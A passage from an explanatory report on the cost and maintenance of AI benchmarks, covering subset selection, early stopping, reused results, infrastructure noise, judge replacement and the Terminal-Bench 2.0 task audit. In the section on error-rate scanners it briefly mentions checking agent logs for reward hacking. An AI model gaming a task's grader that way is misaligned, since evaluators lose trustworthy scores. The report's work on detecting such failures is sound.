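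According to Hugging Face's summary, Perlitz and colleagues found that they could cut the computing for HELM, the large collection of question sets, by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. Flash-HELM therefore saves money by running a low-compute test on every model first and a detailed one only on the top candidates.

If an evaluator has 20 models and 1,000 questions, testing all the models on 100 questions and then the best five on the other 900 takes 6,500 answers instead of 20,000. The cutoff should be generous because, with a standard error of 4.6 points in the first round, a model that finishes just outside the top five could easily belong in it. Screening models this way is especially useful during training, when developers test the same model repeatedly. The Pythia project, for example, released 2,464 saved versions of its 16 models.

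### Whether the savings hold for new models

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on newer models than the ones they had used to choose questions, and it still worked. But they warned that a rapid rise in model ability could cause errors, and recommended updating the anchor questions regularly.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a subset of questions, on 19 benchmarks. Picking questions at random and using regression to predict the missing results beat most of the more elaborate methods. All 11 got much worse when the new models were stronger than the old ones the predictions were based on, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. The paper also introduced a method that consistently beat that average by a modest margin, even for stronger models.

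*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) presents a better method for familiar models. It selects questions that track the total score without duplicating each other, then uses a form of regression that can also account for pairs of questions. On right-or-wrong question sets, using 5–15% of the questions, it beat the alternatives when it had 30 or 50 fully tested models to learn from, but it performed poorly with only 15.

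But the method tends to predict scores that are too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets on models far better or worse than the ones they learned from, because such models may pass every question or fail every question. The method is therefore well suited to checking successive versions of a model during training, but not to testing a new frontier model for the first time.

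Studies from 2026 also disagree about whether IRT chooses better questions than chance does:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?* | 11 benchmarks, 41,871 questions | Smaller sets agreed better with human preferences |
| *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) | 12 models | No reliable advantage over random choice at any size |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) | 192 models, eight safety benchmarks | Predicted performance from 1–3% of the questions |
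| *cua-speedrun* (2026) | Nine models, 32 computer-use tasks | Average error of 8.1 points, against 5.9 for random choice |

The disagreement comes partly from what the rankings were compared with. Zhou and colleagues used people's preferences, while *Laplace-PSN-IRT* used the ranking from the full benchmark, which a random sample tends to reproduce. The number of models probably matters too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or the models' abilities were unevenly spread.

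A maintainer who has full benchmark results for only a few models should choose a subset of the benchmark almost at random. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tested a near-random method called BestRand, which uses a few fully tested models to pick a subset whose scores match the full benchmark's. Its advantage was greatest when only a few such models were available, and the main experiments used five. It stayed close to the best alternatives even when they could learn from hundreds or thousands of models. The few models shouldn't all be weak, because that made the results worse.

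Adaptive testing could help with stronger models because it chooses each question according to the model's earlier answers, so a model that keeps succeeding gets harder questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, ATLAS, which needs far fewer questions and still estimates ability precisely. However, different models answer different questions, which makes a paired comparison harder. Adaptive testing also can't help once a model can already answer the hardest questions in the set.

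### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

The number of tasks limits how far a benchmark can be cut. A 99% cut leaves MMLU with about 140 questions but Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, with one. Agent tasks also overlap less, so one task can't stand in for many others. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measured how well agents' results on one task matched their results on another. The average rank correlation was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A subset that works for agents in one harness also may not work in another.

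Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that agents have passed 30–70% of the time. This follows from IRT, since p × (1 − p) is highest when p, the chance of success, is 50%. To test the rule, Ndzomga repeatedly chose tasks using some agents' results and ranked other agents on those tasks, including agents that arrived later and agents in unfamiliar harnesses. The table's last column gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark for agents that arrived later.

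| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Times fewer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 2.3 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 3.3 | 0.95 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 3.2 | 0.93 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 3.0 | 0.90 |

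Hugging Face rounds the saving to a factor of 2 to 3.5. This is much smaller than the factor of 100 to 200 for question sets, but halving a large bill is still worthwhile. The rule failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range.

On average, random subsets did just as well on Terminal-Bench. But a maintainer draws only one subset, and the worst random draw on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse than choosing at random, because most agents failed all of them.

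These correlations can make the rankings look more reliable than they are. In the test with unfamiliar harnesses, the best methods ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly. But a weak agent and a strong one are easy to tell apart with almost any subset, so the mistakes are probably concentrated among agents of similar ability, which are often the ones people want to compare.

People who can accept larger errors can make larger cuts. *cua-speedrun* kept 50 of 295 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark where agents operate a computer's desktop, and this cut the agents' working time by a factor of 6.6. The aim was to find the agents with the best combinations of speed and score, and the subset identified two of the three.

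Selecting tasks based on past results requires some full runs first. Ndzomga puts the minimum at five to ten agents, and closer to 15 for a stable choice. A maintainer who tests 20 agents on a new benchmark and halves the tasks after the first 15 saves only 12.5% in total. The saving approaches half if the maintainer can start with public results or expects to test hundreds of agents. Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs to check the ranking, and a new selection if the correlation falls below 0.75. A sudden jump in agents' ability also calls for a full run.

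Evaluators can also shorten each attempt. In one example from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. EarlyEval trains two small classifiers on earlier agents' attempts, one to predict success and one to predict failure, using signs such as repeated edits, error messages and overlap with the reference solution. When either classifier is confident enough, EarlyEval stops the attempt and uses the prediction as the score.

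On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of attempts early and saved 26% of the steps. The predictions were 95% accurate, and each agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average. Across Shi and colleagues' three benchmarks, it saved 13–26% of steps. If this saving combined fully with the one from Ndzomga's filter, running 39 of Terminal-Bench's tasks with a fifth fewer steps would cost about 35% of the original amount.

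Stopping attempts early is risky because a new agent may work differently from the old ones. An agent that could recover from a seemingly hopeless position would be marked as failing before it had the chance. Letting a random tenth of the attempts that would otherwise be stopped run to the end would give an ongoing estimate of how often this happens.

### Benchmarks that train models

Some benchmarks can barely be made cheaper because the cost comes from training models. Hugging Face describes one, The Well, which tests designs for neural networks that simulate physical systems such as fluids and supernovae. For each of 16 datasets, the evaluator trains the design from scratch five times, each with a different learning rate (a setting that controls how quickly a network changes during training). Each run takes 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so a complete set of scores requires 80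 runs and 960 GPU-hours.

Querying the trained network less would save almost no GPU time. Dropping a dataset would save 60 GPU-hours but also remove a whole area of physics from the test. Trying fewer learning rates could make a good design look bad because none of the rates tried suited it.

Evaluators can save money by testing something narrower. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that grades the agent's code without running it. This halves the cost of an attempt and cuts the cost of grading by 85%, but it no longer shows whether the code reproduces the paper's results. ResearchGym, where agents do machine-learning research, caps each task at $10 of model use and 12 to 24 hours on one GPU, so it doesn't show what an agent could do with a bigger experiment.

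When the possible network designs are known in advance, someone can train them all once and publish the results in a table. NAS-Bench-101 did this for a fixed collection of designs, using more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Researchers comparing methods for finding good designs can now look up each result instead of training the network, but only for designs in the table.

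### Rankings, thresholds and rare successes

Running only a subset of a benchmark's tasks preserves agents' rankings better than their scores. For example, if the subset overstates every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking is still correct. In Ndzomga's tests, the best methods kept rank correlations of at least 0.90 in every setting. But R², which measures how well the subset predicted the actual scores (1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.65 for unfamiliar harnesses.

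Ndzomga argues that rankings are a more defensible use of a benchmark than absolute scores, because even the full score depends on the harness and an unrepresentative choice of tasks. This is reasonable for leaderboards, but some decisions depend on an absolute score. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. If a subset of those tasks gives a score of 46% with a standard error of 4.6 points, the 95% interval runs from 37% to 55%, and the company can't tell whether its promise applies. The bias that Bowyer and colleagues found makes this worse because it lowers the estimates for the strongest models.

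Rare successes are the hardest thing to measure cheaply. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time. Ten attempts will all fail 60% of the time, and it takes 45 to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Keeping only mid-difficulty tasks removes the hard ones, where a new ability would first appear, and AISI's 20-hour cyberattack exercise would have been among the first tasks cut.

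A maintainer who needs both kinds of information can use the reduced set for routine comparisons and run a few of the hardest tasks outside it, with many attempts and a generous token limit. Those results belong in a separate report, because adding them to the average would distort the ranking.

### Reusing results that someone else has paid for

Evaluators can avoid the cost of a run by reusing published results. Every Eval Ever is a public database of evaluation results in a common format. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, it has about 230,000 results, which would cost up to $370,000 to reproduce. That estimate leaves out agent evaluations, reasoning models and repeated runs, which are much more expensive. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression method combined, but it gives no calculation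 for this and is one of the organisations behind the database.

Stored results make it cheaper to test a new model, though they don't show how it performs. They supply the other half of a paired comparison and the history needed to choose a subset. Researchers are also trying to predict results that nobody has collected. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other results and estimates how reliable each prediction is. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses the stored answers themselves, even when earlier models answered different questions. Such predictions could help an evaluator decide which benchmarks to run first, though models unlike any in the database are likely to be a problem here too.

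A result needs more than a score to be reusable. An Every Eval Ever record has four parts: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means. Contributors can add the model's answer to each question. They can also leave fields blank, and many sources lack basic information. IBM Research reports that model providers named the platform serving the model only 2% of the time, and gave settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, less than 25% of the time.

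For agents, Ndzomga recommends a plain table with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, harness, model and date. It would make sense to add the token and time limits, benchmark version and attempt number.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that releasing the questions, answers and scores should be the norm. Its archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The evaluator has already paid for the answers, so the extra work is converting, checking and uploading them, and software can do some of that.

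Leakage is a more serious objection, because publishing questions and answers makes them more likely to end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests holding some questions back, checking who gets access, or delaying the release. It also argues that publication helps developers recognise benchmark questions and remove them from training data, but this only works if developers want to.

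A table of passes and fails with anonymous task numbers is enough for a paired comparison, for fitting an IRT model or for finding mid-difficulty tasks, and it reveals almost nothing about the answers. EarlyEval, however, learns from full records of agents' attempts. These often contain working solutions, so it is better to restrict access to the records.

Differences in setup can also make a stored result misleading. Scores for nominally the same evaluation can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, Hugging Face researchers traced conflicting MMLU scores for the same Llama model to different harnesses. Every Eval Ever keeps both results when two conflict, so users can see the disagreement but have to work out the cause themselves.

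Before relying on a stored result, an evaluator can rerun the same model on a few dozen of the same tasks and compare the outcomes task by task. Every Eval Ever did this on a larger scale with HELM. Most of the new results matched the official ones, and the paper traced the mismatches to procedural errors.

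## Routine upkeep of software, websites and grading models

Old results are comparable with new ones only if the evaluation keeps working the same way. A maintainer can prevent or catch much of the drift in how it works with six steps, most of them dull and cheap. The costs below are rough figures for a benchmark of about 100 agent tasks.

| Step | When | Failure it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
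| Pin versions | Once, then at planned updates | An outside update changes a task unnoticed | Minutes per package or dataset |
| Store environment images | At each release | A rebuilt environment differs from the original | About $10 a month for storage |
| Rerun reference solutions | Nightly or weekly | A task becomes unsolvable | A few dollars of machine time |
| Watch error rates | Every run | Crashes and blocked websites count as model failures | Tokens for scanning logs, some reading by hand |
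| Test after every change | Every change | A repair breaks something else | About 20 minutes of machine time, up to $15 of model use |
| Log the fix | Every change that could affect scores | People compare scores from different versions | Minutes |

### Pinning versions and storing environments

Pinning a package or dataset means naming the exact version a task uses, so that the task doesn't automatically pick up a newer one. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends identifying a dataset by its commit, a code for one saved state of a repository, rather than by a branch name such as "main", which always points to the newest state. Pinning would have kept the OpenAI library update from breaking some of the programs Chu and colleagues tried to run.

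Pinning everything can also cause failures, because old software may not work with new models. The inspect_evals collection runs on Inspect, a framework that supplies the harness and connects to model providers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists an October fix for a bug that made unrecognised Claude models fail when an agent's tools changed. This bug could have made an evaluator using an older version lose attempts by a new Claude model. It therefore makes sense to freeze a task's own packages and data but update the harness deliberately, with a test run before and after.

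Switching to another framework takes much longer. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* estimated that moving its existing evaluations might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. METR has also switched software and now runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect.

An environment image is a saved copy of a container with its software already installed. Without one, each evaluator has to rebuild the container from a recipe, and some of the packages may have changed or disappeared. The inspect_evals maintainers recommend 35 GB of disk space for the software and data, plus 65 GB for evaluations that use containers. Storing the full 100 GB costs $10 a month at an assumed price of 10 cents per gigabyte per month.

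A container image fixes only the software present when a task starts, though. In the Terminal-Bench task bn-fit-modify, some agents begin by downloading a standard set of Python packages, and those packages can change even if the image doesn't.

Broken environments can leave part of a benchmark untested. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

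### Scheduled checks and error rates

Rerunning the reference solutions uses no model tokens. If Terminal-Bench's 89 solutions took 15 minutes each, one pass would need about 22 machine-hours, or $4.50 at an assumed 20 cents an hour. If the solutions are run weekly and one starts failing though nobody has edited its task, something outside the task has probably changed in the past week.

A deliberately wrong answer is also worth running. The broken overfull-hbox grader might well have passed a correct solution too, so rerunning only the reference solution could have missed the fault.

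The inspect_evals project runs its heaviest tests, such as those that build containers, in a nightly job. When a slow test fails, a maintainer can hand the repair to a coding agent. Under the procedure in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the agent finds the failing test, fixes the cause, checks the fix locally and opens a draft for review. A person must still review and test any AI-written code, so the agent saves more programming time than reviewing time.

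Reference solutions can't reveal problems that only affect real agents, such as a website that starts blocking them. To find these problems, inspect_evals provides scanners that use a language model to check the logs of attempts for failures with outside causes, including CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots), rate limits and missing packages. The scanners also check for correct answers in the wrong format, refusals and reward hacking. The maintainers recommend scanning at least 100 attempts, and warn that the scanners can miss subtle problems.

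The share of attempts with outside failures is worth recording for every run. If it rises from 2% to 6% for the same agent, the environment is a more likely cause than the agent.

### How infrastructure settings move coding scores

Anthropic's staff noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The high error rate led to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), which measures how much infrastructure affects scores and traces the mismatch to how the two setups enforced resource limits.

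Each Terminal-Bench task recommends an amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster treated that amount as a strict limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's hosting provider allowed temporary overruns. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six different allowances, including these three:

| Allowance | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
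|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 percentage points (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the agents that had crashed weren't on track to answer correctly. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Agents could then use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

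The memory limit can therefore change what a task measures. On bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a statistical model, agents that started by installing the usual data-science packages ran out of memory under the strict limit before writing any of the solution. Agents that coded the mathematics themselves avoided this problem.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each, and quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

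Anthropic recommends that each task specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container is killed. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance would explain. A limit of three times the recommended amount met this test for Terminal-Bench. Finding the right limit for another benchmark takes at least two full runs, one at each setting. Even then, the runs may miss a real difference, as scores across Anthropic's moderate range of settings still varied by almost 2 points.

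Chance alone can move scores by similar amounts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. Scores based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove the effect of a memory limit, which applies to every run. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the two setups are known to match.

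Its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. They haven't measured the effect, but spreading runs over several days is a cheap precaution.

### Testing a repair and recording it

A repair can introduce a new fault, so every change needs a test. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* calls for automated tests of any important code that changed, followed by a short run on a few samples, such as ten, and suggests using a cheap model. Aleph Alpha Research's *Testing* describes a similar arrangement. The automated tests for each change take about 20 minutes, including five to build a container image, and slower tests run separately.

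Testing ten samples is enough to catch a fault that affects half the tasks, but has about a 35% chance of missing one that affects a tenth of them. After a major change, the inspect_evals workflow calls for a fuller report on three models from at least two providers. Each model runs on the whole dataset or $5 worth of it, whichever is cheaper, so the report costs at most $15.

The workflow sets a minimum of 20 samples. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A report based on so few samples can therefore show that the evaluation runs, but not that the repair left scores unchanged. Running the same tasks before and after the repair gives a more precise comparison.

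The last step is to record what changed. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task a label such as 3-D. The number goes up when a change could make scores incomparable, such as a new prompt, a dataset change or a bug fix that affects results. The letter advances when a change could break the commands people use to run the task. Every new version needs a changelog entry, and each run's log includes the task's version.

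Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* lists changelog entries for MLE-bench, which moved from version 3-A to 4-B in one week of February 2026, when maintainers lengthened a time limit and made processors and memory adjustable. An entry takes minutes to write, but without it, someone comparing runs from before and after that week could mistake the effect of the new settings for a difference between models.

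### How inspect_evals outgrew its first routine

The project began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect. It had more than 70 evaluations when Abbas and colleagues described eight months of maintaining it. Volunteers did part of the work, in five-week cohorts of 5 to 10 engineers under one technical project manager. They spent a week learning the system, wrote a plan for the manager and another volunteer to review, and then wrote the code. They checked each other's results in pairs.

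A cohort provided 25 to 50 person-weeks of volunteer time, though many volunteers were presumably part-time. The programme still needed paid coordination, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported. The UK AI Security Institute funded development and maintenance.

Much of the checking was slow. New implementations fairly often missed the project's 5% target for matching published results because the original papers omitted details such as the temperature setting. Someone had to investigate each miss, and maintainers had to repeat the manual tests whenever an implementation changed. Abbas and colleagues call this overhead substantial but don't say how many hours it took.

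This work grows with the number of evaluations. If each evaluation changed twice a year and each retest took two hours, 70 evaluations would need 280 hours of retesting a year and 120 would need 480. By 2026 the project had more than 120 evaluations, containing over 200 tasks, and its maintainers decided that keeping them all in one package wasn't sustainable.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. The first is that evaluations in one package share dependencies, so pinning a version for one can conflict with what another needs. The second is that the checks needed before acceptance to make evaluations reliable for users also put off contributors.

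On 8 May 2026, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file pointing to a particular commit. Users install each evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another. Automated checks confirm that the commit exists, and an AI reviewer looks for security problems and checks that the code appears runnable. When authors update an evaluation, they have to submit the new commit to change the version listed in the register.

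This moves most of the upkeep to the authors. It should save the central team a lot of work, but an author can stop maintaining an evaluation that is still in the register. Most quality checks are now information for users rather than conditions for acceptance. The older evaluations also remain in the package and still need maintenance.

By September 2026 the project had also restricted repairs, accepting code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The restriction suggests that reviewing other people's code had become a bottleneck, although the notice doesn't include a reason.

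Upkeep has continued under Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that now maintains the collection. Numbered versions came out about once a week between version 0.22.0 on 25 September and the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November.

### Tasks that depend on live websites

A maintainer can't keep someone else's website from changing. One solution is to give agents a saved copy of the websites they need. Every agent then sees the same pages, and the copy needs little more upkeep than any other stored environment. But agents can search only the saved pages, which is much easier than searching the whole web.

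*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) rejects frozen copies for this reason. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject online and makes a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The paper also rejects the Internet Archive's saved pages, because the archive limits how quickly agents can search and has broken copies of some niche sites.

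KNOWS aims for time-independent tasks, whose answers should stay the same and appear on several websites so that a task still works if one site closes. This isn't possible for every realistic task. One task is to make a spreadsheet of investments, and its grader compares the stock prices with current market data. The grader can therefore handle changing prices, but it will fail if its data source changes.

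*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines live browsing with frozen evidence. Its 130 tasks require long web searches, and agents must cite the pages they used. Before grading, software saves the text and a screenshot of every cited page, so the judge can check a price against the saved page even if the shop later changes it.

This keeps the grading stable, but an agent tested a year later will still face a different web. Gou and colleagues left out answers that change constantly, such as exchange rates, but 57 of their tasks explicitly depend on the date or on information that changes often. Some saved pages were incomplete. Some websites blocked the software, so people had to open those pages by hand. In a check of 720 judgements, four were wrong because the necessary text was in a collapsed section of the page.

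Both teams also promise periodic checks and ask users to report outdated tasks. If a change to a website makes a task much harder or impossible, they will update the task or replace it with a similar one. Gill and colleagues say more specifically that they will check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose graders rely on data from websites. They will do this by hand at first, because they consider it more reliable, and switch to automatic checks once tests show that these are consistently accurate.

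If each of those 43 items takes ten minutes, one round takes about seven hours and costs roughly $143 at the $20 an hour the team paid research assistants. Monthly rounds would take 86 hours a year. Replacing tasks could easily cost more, since a KNOWS task takes 9–18 hours of expert work to create and ten would take 90–180 hours.

Neither policy specifies how often the checks will happen or how many tasks are likely to break. A maintainer can estimate the breakage rate from the first few rounds of checks. If 2 of 43 items break in a month and that rate continues, about 43% will have broken within a year. A benchmark that breaks this quickly needs frequent checks and a budget for replacements, while one that loses a single item in six months needs fewer checks.

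### Replacing a judge or a simulated user

Language models that grade answers can change too. Mind2Web 2, for example, uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge. Grading stops with an error if the provider withdraws the model. If the provider instead points the same name at a newer version, the grading standards change, possibly without anyone noticing. Using a dated name, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, reduces the risk of a silent change, but the provider can still withdraw that version.

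A new judge can change the scores even if it is equally capable. Suppose an agent answers half the questions correctly, and the two judges make different mistakes:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers it accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 5% | 15% |
| Agent's score | 47.5% | 55% |

The agent gains 7.5 points without getting any better. A maintainer who knows the new judge's error rates can correct the score:

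corrected score = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the new judge, this is (0.55 − 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.15), or 50%.

The error rates have to come from answers with trusted labels. Inspect Evals recommends starting with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger judge. For judges that score on a scale, its calibration tool fits a non-decreasing curve that converts the judge's scores into the trusted ones. The tool also gives a confidence interval, and if the interval is too wide to separate the systems being compared, the maintainer needs more labels.

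A hundred labels may not be enough. In the example above, if 50 of the labelled answers are correct and 50 are wrong, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone gives the corrected score a standard error of about 3.7 points. Halving that would take about 400 labels. The labelled answers should also come from all the agents in the comparison, because a judge may wrongly accept answers in one agent's style more often than in another's.

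Human evaluators also make mistakes. In the Mind2Web 2 check, the human evaluator and the automated judge disagreed 35 times, and on a second look the human was wrong in 27 of those cases. Someone should therefore review disagreements before using human labels to correct a judge.

The best time to switch judges is while the old one is still available, because the maintainer can then grade the same saved answers with both and measure how much the scores change, without running any agents again. For PaperBench, grading one saved attempt at each of the 20 papers would cost about $1,300 at o3-mini's original price, compared with about $9,700 for a new run. If the old judge is no longer available, the maintainer can still regrade the saved answers with the new one and replace the old scores.

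A maintainer can keep a copy of an open-weight judge, so it remains available even if its developer withdraws it. However, someone has to pay for the machine that runs it, and the judge may become too weak to grade the work of much better agents.

Simulated users are harder to replace. In TAU-bench, a language model plays the customer while the agent tries to help. If a new customer model volunteers a booking number that the old one gave only when asked, the conversation changes and the agent's job becomes easier. Regrading saved conversations can't measure the effect, so the maintainer has to run several agents again with the new customer and compare their results task by task.

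At the prices Hugging Face compiled, running five agents through TAU-bench Airline could cost from under $2 to $900. If the harness and other settings haven't changed, evaluators can compare the new results with the old ones. Otherwise they need to rerun the agents with both the old and new simulated customers, which is possible only while the model that played the old customer is still available.

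## Auditing and repairing faulty tasks

Routine checks catch tasks that used to work and then broke. They rarely catch a task that was faulty from the start, such as one whose tests reject correct answers, because nothing about it changes. To find these faults, people or AI models have to audit each task by comparing its instruction with its grader, its reference solution and real attempts.

### Why faults emerge late

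Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible to pass because their tests are faulty. A model that solves 30% of the other 90 tasks fails 73 in total, and the faulty tasks account for only 14% of its failures. A later model that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails 19, and the same 10 tasks account for more than half. Auditing the later model's failures also takes less work, because reviewers have 19 tasks to read instead of 73.

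Stronger models also write valid solutions that the task's author didn't expect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder's name for any application whose own name was unreadable. Two agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

Saturation can be a good time to audit a benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues describe how high scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, exposed problems with its tasks. They released a corrected version.

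### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit, step by step

Buchanan and colleagues gave three AI agents separate jobs in their audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and left the final decisions to people.

The evidence collector gathers a task's files, records of earlier attempts and complaints from public trackers. It organises this material without judging it.

The auditor then checks whether the instruction is complete, whether the task is solvable, and whether the tests accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. It gives the task one main label (no fault, a mismatch between instruction and tests, drift, or an environment problem) and drafts a repair. The team chose these labels after a trial with 15 tasks and about 1,500 attempts. Reports that use a short list of labels tied to likely repairs are easier to compare than open-ended criticism.

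The verifier challenges the auditor's report. It runs the reference solution, looks for missing evidence and checks that the proposed repair deals with the cause. The team added this step because auditors working alone didn't reliably spot drift.

An automated check also rebuilds the environment and confirms that the reference solution passes. The agents get at most five tries at a repair and can't change the benchmark themselves, so a maintainer reads each proposal and decides whether to accept it. Some repairs that users had suggested only hid the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern in the tests.

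The audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks. The AI company Z.ai had already flagged 11 of them in its own repaired version, public reports had identified five, and the audit itself identified 14. Two tasks are included in two of these counts.

| Cause | Tasks | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and tests disagree | 16 | polyglot-rust-c | Loosen the tests or state the missing requirement |
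| Task drift | 12 | build-pov-ray | Remove the outside dependency or pin its version |
| Environment problem | 8 | gpt2-codegolf | Raise the limit on memory, time or processors |

Some tasks had more than one cause, so the numbers add up to 36.

The AI workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of 28 faulty tasks. This is a precision of 57.1% (20 of 35) and a recall of 71.4% (20 of 28). The workflow had helped to produce the list, so an independent test could easily give worse results. On the other hand, the team turned off web search for this test, so the auditors couldn't look up public complaints as they normally would.

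Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 mostly agreed when auditing tasks, with a kappa of 0.80 on the main label (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Cheaper models agreed moderately well on whether a task was faulty (0.55 to 0.77) but poorly on whether drift was the cause (0.21 to 0.41). Buchanan and colleagues therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution to detect drift.

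### How the repairs changed scores

The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points. The ranking of the 19 agents changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions and no agent moving more than three places. Large leads on the old version are therefore fairly trustworthy, but a lead of a few points could disappear after repairs.

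Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks, counting both increases and decreases. Each of the five rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Pass rates fell on ten tasks, in some cases because the old tests had accepted wrong answers. The average pass rate across all 89 tasks rose by only about 4 percentage points.

The repairs mostly helped strong agents, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, did worse on the new version. The faults had therefore made the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it was.

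A time or memory limit can also be faulty. Buchanan and colleagues set the minimum limit at 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests need, which makes the task feasible but doesn't guarantee that a slow agent will finish. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.

Raising the time limit cut the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's scores in Codex and Terminus-2 from 30 points to 5. Small open-weight models also solved more tasks but levelled off well below the best models, so the time limit was only part of the reason for their lower scores.

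The repairs were still needed with longer time limits, because more time can't help an agent when the tests reject its correct answer. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on the repaired version and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. The team decided against tuning the limit for each task because this would have required many more runs and further subjective choices.

Terminal-Bench has since moved on. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, includes results from Terminal-Bench 4.0.

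### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

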